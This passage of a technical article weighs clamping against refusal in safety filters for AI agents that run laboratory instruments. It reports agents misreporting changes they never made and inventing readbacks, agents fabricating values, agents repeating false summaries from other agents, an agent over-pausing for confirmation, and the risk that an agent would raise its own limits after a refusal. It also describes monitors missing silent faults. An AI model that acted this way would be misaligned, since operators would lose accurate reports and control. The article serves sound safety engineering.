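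Clamping resembles a common failure in customer-service tests. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied agents that handle airline bookings with tools that accept any well-formed command. In 78 percent of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error. The agent could judge the result only from its own commands and the tools' reports of success, like an agent whose reactor commands are clamped.

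False feedback can also be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefited from accurate tools did worse with persistently misleading tools than agents that received no evidence from tools. This favours refusing the request for 150 °C, because an agent without a result for that temperature can still reason from the three correct results.

### Telling the agent to check

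A laboratory that wants to keep silent clamping could instruct its agents to distrust replies, but the evidence on such instructions is mixed. Warnings helped in the calculator experiment, and instructions to verify reduced the adoption of false content with all three tools in Yang and colleagues' study. But when Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, detection of silent faults stayed at about 60 percent. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial results, because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

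The calculator warning probably worked because the models could redo the sums themselves. A model can't work out a reactor's setpoint by reasoning, so telling it to be careful isn't enough. The instruction has to name the check, such as reading back the setpoint after every write.

The check also has to be independent of the fault. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) introduces a test for data-analysis agents in which the response to a follow-up check can be corrupted too. A laboratory driver could cause the same problem if it stored the requested 150 °C and returned that number whenever the agent asked for the setpoint. The check would then make the agent more confident in the wrong temperature.

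QuEra's program for recovering a laser's frequency, which Claude developed, had to handle a physical version of this problem, because a disturbed laser can settle at the wrong wavelength and still look stable. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that the program reports success only if one signal shows that the laser is locked and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength. In the few trials where it failed, it did not report success. A specialist supervised the development and more than once stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong.

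An automatic supervisor is a weaker safeguard if it waits for an error. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to monitor each agent. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent when data were incomplete. In 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data, it never acted because its step-by-step review started only after an error had appeared. A silent clamp produces no error, so it wouldn't trigger the review either.

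### What explicit errors cost

Errors have drawbacks too, as two laboratories found when testing the Model Hardware Standard. At Genentech, Claude was optimising how fast a liquid handler draws up and dispenses water and a protein solution. The protein solution formed bubbles, which caused an error. According to noze, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the fault was physical and tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, which it did for the rest of the run.

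The error message didn't prevent a bad decision, because the Genentech agent mistook a physical fault for a software one. Suppressing the error would hardly have helped, since bubbles also distort the volume drawn up and the final optical reading. A refused temperature is easier to interpret, because the cause is a number that the message can include. If the software silently clamps the temperature instead, an agent may make the opposite mistake and take the software limit for a broken heater.

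QuEra had trouble with delays because Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before any step it considered even slightly risky. Some experiments sat paused all night. The agent's own caution caused these pauses, but a filter's refusal could easily have the same effect. If an agent is refused at 10 pm and waits for a person who arrives at 8 am, the laboratory loses ten hours. A silent clamp would have kept the reactor running. QuEra accepted the delays, and noze quotes its view that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". A laboratory can avoid much of the delay by letting a refused agent choose another permitted experiment without asking.

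Agents don't always respond well to a refusal. In Kraishan's trials, they called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5 to 22.2 percent of faults, depending on the fault type. They rarely repeated the identical call, so an agent refused at 150 °C is more likely to try 145 °C than 150 °C again. When Kaynar and colleagues denied agents permission to read a file and prevented them from changing that permission, 78.1 percent of runs ended in an honest report of failure and only 6.6 percent in a correct answer. When the researchers let agents change it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. Changing the permission was legitimate in that test, but an agent with access to a reactor's configuration file might respond to a refusal by raising the 120 °C limit. The laboratory therefore has to keep the limits where the agent can read them but not change them.

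### Whether a notice reaches the agent

A filter could clamp the value and notify the agent, which would avoid both the false belief and the overnight stop. This works only if the software between the filter and the model passes the notice on. Some of that software may reduce every reply to success or failure, for example by treating OPC UA's "Good_Clamped" as a plain "Good". The model then receives "OK", even though the filter reported the change correctly.

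A notice can also be lost when software shortens a long reply. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* examines whether a model knows how the software around it interpreted its actions. It describes an agent whose software had to shorten long outputs, and reports that simply cutting off the end worked badly because it contained useful information. If a driver returns an hour of temperature readings and puts "applied 120 instead of 150" on the last line, that line may be cut.

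The notice may also go to a different agent from the one that interprets the experiment. QuEra's development loop used four separate instances of Claude, according to noze. One proposed a change, one wrote it into the program, one ran the program and logged each step, and one read the log and decided what to do next. A notice that reached only the third instance would be useless unless it also went into the log. Agents also tend to trust one another's summaries. When Yang and colleagues had agents use another agent's report to answer questions about long documents, the agents adopted a false claim in the report 94.7 percent of the time. If the agent at the instrument writes "ran at 150 °C", the agent that writes the paper will probably repeat it.

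Researchers at the University of Maryland use an agent to control a trapped-ion experiment, with a design that prevents one kind of unnoticed change. No command can reach the hardware without an authorisation code tied to the command's exact contents. If software changed a value from 150 to 120 after authorisation, the code would no longer match and the command would not run. The instrument itself could still clamp the value after receiving the command.

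The agents in Kraishan's trials relied strongly on error messages, so a notice may get less attention than an error even if it reaches the model. "Requested 150, applied 120" is much plainer than a corrupted number, so agents would probably miss it less often, but these studies didn't test such a message. A laboratory can test its whole system by sending a request for 150 °C to a simulated reactor, letting the filter clamp it, and asking the agent what temperature the reaction ran at.

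## When limiting a value is the better choice, and how to report it

Clamping is usually better than refusal when another command will follow almost immediately. A heater controller may recalculate the power ten times a second, and nobody will report any single value as a condition of the experiment. A request for 150 °C with one hour of dosing is different, because the laboratory will record the yield as the result of those conditions.

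### Streamed commands and declared conditions

A streamed command is one of a rapid series in which the sender measures each result and adjusts the next value. A declared condition is a value chosen for a whole experiment or one stage of it.

| | Streamed command | Declared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Heater power | Reactor temperature for a run |
| Time until the next command | A millisecond to a few seconds | Minutes to days |
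| What corrects an error | The next calculation | Nothing, unless the requester checks |
| What the record needs | The resulting temperature | The value itself |

Rejecting out-of-range values can disable a controller that sends a stream of commands. The controller in the windup example calculates 300 percent power for a cold vessel. If the heater rejected every value above 100 percent, it would never switch on. The vessel would stay cold, the controller's running total would keep growing, and each request would be further out of range than the last.

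Rejecting a command can also leave a heater on. Suppose a vessel needs 30 percent power to stay at 80 °C, the controller's running total is 30, and an operator lowers the setpoint to 60 °C. The error is now −20 degrees, so the controller calculates 5 × (−20) + 30 = −70 percent. A heater can't deliver negative power. If the heater rejects the value, it stays at 30 percent and holds the vessel at 80 °C indefinitely. Clamping the value to zero lets the vessel start to cool.

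Clamping is safe here only if the measurement behind the calculation is sound, as Dalesio pointed out in 2002. To prevent windup, the controller also needs the applied value. A clamp that lasts too long can indicate a fault. In the windup example, full power should heat the vessel from 20 to 80 °C in 30 minutes, so the software should raise an alarm if the heater is still at its limit after an hour.

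Frequent commands can be parts of one declared condition, such as a flow profile, in which case they aren't a stream in this sense. Suppose a program raises a pump's flow steadily from 0 to 12 mL per minute over 12 minutes, sending a new value every second. The planned volume is 72 mL. If the pump clamps the flow at 10 mL per minute, it delivers 70 mL, and the program never makes up the difference because it doesn't measure the volume.

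### Robot arms and predictive safety filters

A fast system can limit some commands and reject others, as Franka Robotics' research arms do. The company's *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* divides the requirements for these arms into two levels. If a path breaks only a "recommended" condition, the arm follows an adjusted path. If it breaks a "necessary" condition, such as a joint's maximum speed, the arm stops and reports an error.

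An older manual from Franka Robotics describes how its robot arm, which receives 1,000 commands a second, handles missing ones. The arm first extrapolates from earlier commands, for example by assuming constant acceleration. After 20 milliseconds without a command, it stops with an error. At one metre per second, the arm would travel two centimetres in that time.

The software in that manual could also limit how fast the commands changed. Each message from the arm included the values it had last received and was following, so the sender could detect an alteration a millisecond later. The manual warns that limiting a jerky signal can make the arm unstable, and strongly recommends switching the limiter off for the first tests of a new controller, when it could hide a bad design.

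A predictive safety filter makes a more careful correction by planning several steps ahead. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter looks for a sequence of commands *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ that minimises

‖*u*₀ − *u*requested‖

while satisfying two conditions. Every predicted state must stay within the limits, and the last one must lie in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. The filter then sends only *u*₀ and plans again at the next step. For a reactor, the backup plan might be to stop the pump and hold the temperature until most of the reagent has reacted. The pump could keep running only as long as that plan would still work.

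If the filter can't find a new plan, it carries out the next step of the previous one. If it reaches the end of that plan without finding another, the known controller takes over, so there is always a command to send.

These guarantees depend on the predictive model. The 2018 method allows for some uncertainty and guarantees safety only at a chosen level of probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrated both methods in simulation. A laboratory could build a similar model for a well-understood heater, but it would lack the data to build one for a new reaction.

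### Corrections smaller than the instrument's accuracy

Declared conditions can also be worth clamping if the correction is small enough. Suppose the limit is 120.00 °C and a rounding error in a unit conversion turns a request for 120 °C into 120.03 °C. With the activation energy of 80 kJ/mol used earlier, clamping changes the reaction rate by about 0.2 percent, while the reactor's ordinary temperature variation of up to 0.5 °C changes it by about 3 percent. Refusing the request would delay the experiment without any benefit.

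A filter can handle such cases with a tolerance *ε* for each setting. For an upper limit *U*, the rule is:

- if *r* ≤ *U*, send *r*
- if *U* < *r* ≤ *U* + *ε*, send *U* and report both values
- if *r* > *U* + *ε*, refuse

With a limit of 120 °C and a tolerance of 0.1 °C, the filter changes a request for 120.03 °C to 120.00 °C and refuses one for 121 °C. It should send the limit rather than the requested value, because accepting values within the tolerance would in effect raise the limit to 120.1 °C. The reply and the log should include both the requested and sent values, since an optimiser may need either one.

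The tolerance has to reflect how much error the experiment can accept, as well as the instrument's precision. A tolerance of one second might be reasonable for a stirrer, but it would be too large for the X-ray mirrors of Penkov and colleagues. Their layers are 2 to 4 nm thick and have to be accurate to about 0.02 to 0.04 nm. Ruthenium builds up at 0.047 nm per second, so shortening a shutter's opening by one second would make the layer too thin.

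### Refusals in the middle of a procedure

Refusing a command is least attractive when earlier commands have already changed the sample. Suppose an agent sends an hour-long dosing procedure one step at a time to the example reactor, which is at 120 °C. Halfway through, it requests a flow of 10.5 mL per minute from a pump with a limit of 10. The filter refuses the command, and the agent's script stops the pump and exits before dosing is complete.

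The vessel has now received half the reagent, and at the earlier rates about 39 percent of the full charge is still unreacted. If the script also switches off the heating, the reaction slows and much of that reagent stays unreacted. If the reactor holds 120 °C with the pump off, the unreacted share falls to about 13 percent in another hour. Stopping everything is therefore a poor response to an error here. The Huddersfield explosion also followed a stopped feed and overcooling.

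Clamping the flow to 10 mL per minute would have been better in this case. If the script measures out a fixed volume, the remaining reagent enters about 5 percent more slowly, which slightly reduces the build-up. If it runs the pump for a fixed time, the vessel gets slightly too little reagent, so the agent still needs notice of the clamp.

Limiting a value is even easier to justify when the command is meant to reduce a danger. Clamping the earlier request for 10 °C would start to cool the overheating reactor, but reagent may build up in the colder mixture if the pump keeps running. The laboratory should therefore prepare an emergency action that both stops the feed and cools the vessel, rather than rely on clamping the temperature alone.

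### Refusals that name the limit and the alternatives

A refusal does little harm if the requester can respond quickly. In Joo and Kim's dry-air plant, the filter refused an agent's attempt to change a drying rotor's setting. Ten seconds later, the agent raised the humidity setpoint instead, which the filter allowed. The air reached its target and stayed there until the run ended.

Joo and Kim gave the agents a goal but didn't tell them which one setting they could change or what its limits were, so the agents had to learn both from refusals. The filter refused 25 of the 61 commands it received in 14 runs. Fifteen named a forbidden setting, nine exceeded the total change allowed, and one was too large a step. Clamping couldn't have helped with the 15, because a forbidden setting has no nearest permitted value. A list of permitted settings would probably have prevented most of them. One run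 ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting changes after using up the total allowed, so a refusal should also include how much of any such allowance remains.

In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at the Advanced Photon Source define the correct response to a dangerous motor request as refusing it with an informative error and sending no command to the motor. They tested four models on 50 difficult scenarios each, using a simulated motor controller. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command when the software enforced five checks, but 15 did when the same rules were only in the model's instructions. This is good evidence for enforcing limits in code, but clamping in code could also have kept the motors within range. One of the checks refuses any move longer than half the motor's travel, which can catch a misplaced decimal point even if the target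 is within range.

*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a filter for wet laboratories that checks whether each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible. For example, the filter blocks a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while still holding a test tube. If a command fails a check, the filter stops it and produces a structured report of the violation, which the agent uses to make a new plan.

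For the request for 150 °C with one hour of dosing, a useful reply could contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Refused; no part of the request ran |
| Request | Run 17, command 3: 150 °C, dosing over 1 hour |
| Limit exceeded | Reactor temperature, upper limit 120 °C |
| Reason for the limit | The seal fails at 130 °C |
| Current state | Setpoint 80 °C, pump off |
| Permitted temperatures | 20 to 120 °C |
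| Permitted combination | At 120 °C, dosing over at least 1.7 hours |
| Limits in force | Version 12, at 14:02:10 UTC |
| Next step | A new request within these limits needs no approval |

The permitted combination keeps the highest temperature below 190 °C if the cooling fails. The filter can include this combination only if it has a model of how the reagent builds up. Without one, the reply should state that the range covers only temperature. Otherwise, the agent might treat 120 °C with one hour of dosing as approved.

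Returning a set of options is better than suggesting a single replacement. A suggestion of "120 °C, 1.7 hours" would be safe, but the agent might accept it without considering whether slower dosing, a lower temperature or a different reactor would answer its question better. The last field matters too, because an agent that stops to ask permission after every refusal could lose a whole night.

### Clamping on request and clamping with acknowledgement

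Some requesters want the nearest permitted value. In the ISIS example, the cryostat script requests 310 K, but 300 K may be acceptable. The requester could make clamping part of the request by adding a field such as "if out of range: use the limit", and could also set a maximum correction of, say, 15 K.

Clamping is most valuable for a script that can't respond to an error. Rejecting a command can leave the instrument idle all night, while a clamped one-hour measurement wastes at most that hour if the script then moves on to other samples. An agent that can choose a new experiment in ten seconds gains much less from clamping.

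Refusal should still be the default, because a programmer who forgets the field hasn't agreed to clamping. The laboratory should offer the option only for settings that can safely change independently of the others. Otherwise, an agent that added the field to every request would bring back the problems of clamping one value in a recipe.

When a value must be clamped without waiting for permission, the software can clamp it immediately and hold the agent's next command until the agent acknowledges the change. If the software only sends a notice, the agent can easily miss it. In *How to Detect OPC UA Foundation success codes*, a post on an automation company's forum, JackLin described a control screen with ranges that depended on the user's role. The system clamped values outside the range and sent the code "Good_Clamped", but JackLin didn't know how to detect the code and show users why their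 value had changed. Another member worried that the information wasn't available by default. Even when a program detects the code, the code doesn't include the reason for the change.

The acknowledgement should be a separate command that repeats the applied value, such as "acknowledge 120 °C". A sentence in the agent's report isn't enough. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented readbacks.

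### Checking the whole procedure before the first step

A laboratory can avoid many half-finished experiments by checking every command before it runs any of them. PUDA, by Ren and colleagues, has separate commands for validating and running a protocol. The sputtering system of Penkov and colleagues can also check a recipe without operating the hardware. This is particularly useful there because a stack of several hundred layer pairs takes three to five hours to deposit, and an error near the end could waste all of it. If the checker has no list of valid commands to compare with the recipe, it reports that it can't validate the recipe and doesn't pass it.

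*Safe-SDL* proposes a more complete procedure, modelled on database transactions, in which a set of changes either all take effect or none do. The request for 150 °C would go through it as follows:

| Phase | What the software does | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Logs the requested change and the agent's reasoning | 150 °C, dosing over one hour |
| Read | Reserves the equipment and records its current state | Reactor and pump reserved; setpoint 80 °C |
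| Undergo | Simulates the whole path to the target | The mixture passes 120 °C on its way to 150 °C |
| Test | Compares the simulation with the limits | The request fails, and the software aborts and logs it |
| Do | Sends the commands and monitors the sensors | Not reached |
| Confirm | Checks that the final state matches the target, then releases the equipment | Not reached |

The agent could then request 120 °C with dosing over 1.7 hours, which would pass. Simulating the whole temperature path can also catch a reactor that would briefly overshoot 120 °C on its way to a permitted setpoint. However, the simulation will detect the danger of built-up reagent only if the model includes the reaction and a cooling failure. Reserving the equipment prevents another agent from changing the temperature between the test and the run.

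The Confirm phase can expose a silent clamp by a downstream component. Suppose the reactor's driver has an outdated limit of 110 °C and lowers the approved 120 °C to match without reporting it. If the tolerance is 1 °C, the final check fails. By then the pump may have delivered all the reagent, although monitoring during the Do phase might catch the difference sooner. A careful laboratory would make heating and dosing separate transactions, so that the pump starts only after the software has confirmed the temperature.

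If something goes wrong during the Do phase, a laboratory can't restore its earlier state as a database can, because it can't take reagent back out of a mixture. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback", which for a partly dosed reactor would have to mean a safe holding state, such as keeping the temperature steady with the pump off. The framework aborts a declared change that fails its test, but once a change is approved, it uses control barrier functions to correct the continuous commands that carry it out. *Safe-SDL* is a proposal and doesn't measure how often its transactions would catch a fault.

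### Approving the exact contents of a command

With the trapped-ion filter of Wang and colleagues, a program can't run without a token, a digital permit that covers only the exact contents the filter approved. If a value changes after approval, the agent has to submit a new request to run the program with that value.

The filter issues a token automatically if the program passes its simulated check. A person has to issue the token for sensitive actions, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, and for instruments that the simulation doesn't cover. An automatic token works only once, so two programs can't share it, but a person can issue one that allows several uses.

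The filter stores its approval of a program, so rerunning identical text skips the simulation, but changing even one character triggers a new simulation. Each run still needs a new token.

Strict refusal could be impractical if it often blocked legitimate work. Wang and colleagues tested the filter on 631 realistic calibration programs, and it approved all of them. The programs covered cooling the ions and measuring their response to laser pulses. If future programs resemble the test set, the true rate of false rejections is below about 0.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

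The result is strong evidence for routine calibration, where every step is fixed before the program takes a measurement. Programs whose next step depends on a measurement are harder to check, because the simulation always returns a count of zero photons and so follows only one of the possible branches. The filter therefore rejects such programs when it detects them. Wang and colleagues plan to accept only a fixed list of programming constructs, which would improve safety but could block legitimate programs that use others.

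### A hard limit behind the refusal

Equipment still needs its own limits when a filter refuses requests. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes four layers of protection: checks on the form and values of each command, hardware interlocks, operator approval, and the facility's own rules. In the sputtering system of Penkov and colleagues, the interlocks act on the path shared by the agent and the operator's control panel, so they block the agent from any action they would block from the panel.

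For the reactor, whose seal fails at 130 °C, the filter could refuse setpoints above 120 °C while a separate hardware device limits the heating at 125 °C and sounds an alarm. The five-degree gap between the two limits allows for a small overshoot without false alarms. If the hardware limit ever acts, a command bypassed the filter, a sensor failed or the reaction produced too much heat, and someone should investigate before the next run.

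The hardware may also need time to become safe after a refusal or an alarm. Penkov and colleagues found that aborting a recipe started a shutdown of about 30 seconds, but the abort command returned long before the shutdown finished. An open dialog box could also stall the shutdown until an operator closed it. An agent should therefore wait for a reading that confirms the safe state before it sends anything else.

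### Choosing a response

A laboratory can choose a response by asking four questions in order:

1. **What type of command is it?** If the sender measures the result and will send another value before the process can change much, limit the value and return what was applied. Raise an alarm if the limiting persists.
2. **How large is the correction?** If a declared value is within the tolerance for that setting, apply the limit and report both values.
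3. **What would a delay do?** If keeping the present settings is dangerous, carry out an emergency action prepared in advance, raise an alarm and hold further requests until someone acknowledges it.
4. **Did the requester choose other settings to go with this one?** If so, refuse the whole request and return the permitted combinations. If not, clamp only if the request allows it, and otherwise refuse.

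If a temperature controller calculates 130 percent power for a cold vessel, limiting the value to 100 percent is the better choice because the controller will recalculate in a tenth of a second. The system runs the heater at 100 percent and reports that figure to the controller.

An optimiser requests 120.03 °C from a reactor with a limit of 120.00 °C and a tolerance of 0.1 °C. The temperature is a declared condition, but the correction is too small to affect the result. The reactor runs at 120.00 °C, and the reply includes both the requested and the applied temperatures.

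An agent requests 10 °C, below the lower limit of 20 °C, because a partly dosed reaction is overheating. The 10 °C difference is too large to ignore, but rejecting the command would leave the reactor hot. The software stops the pump, sets the temperature to 20 °C and calls an operator.

An agent requests 12 mL of solution A and 6 mL of solution B from a liquid handler that can dispense at most 10 mL of either into one vessel. The filter rejects both requests and returns the limit, because the ratio of A to B matters and a delay does no harm before dispensing starts. The agent can then prepare two vessels with 6 mL of A and 3 mL of B in each, which keeps both the ratio and the total volume.
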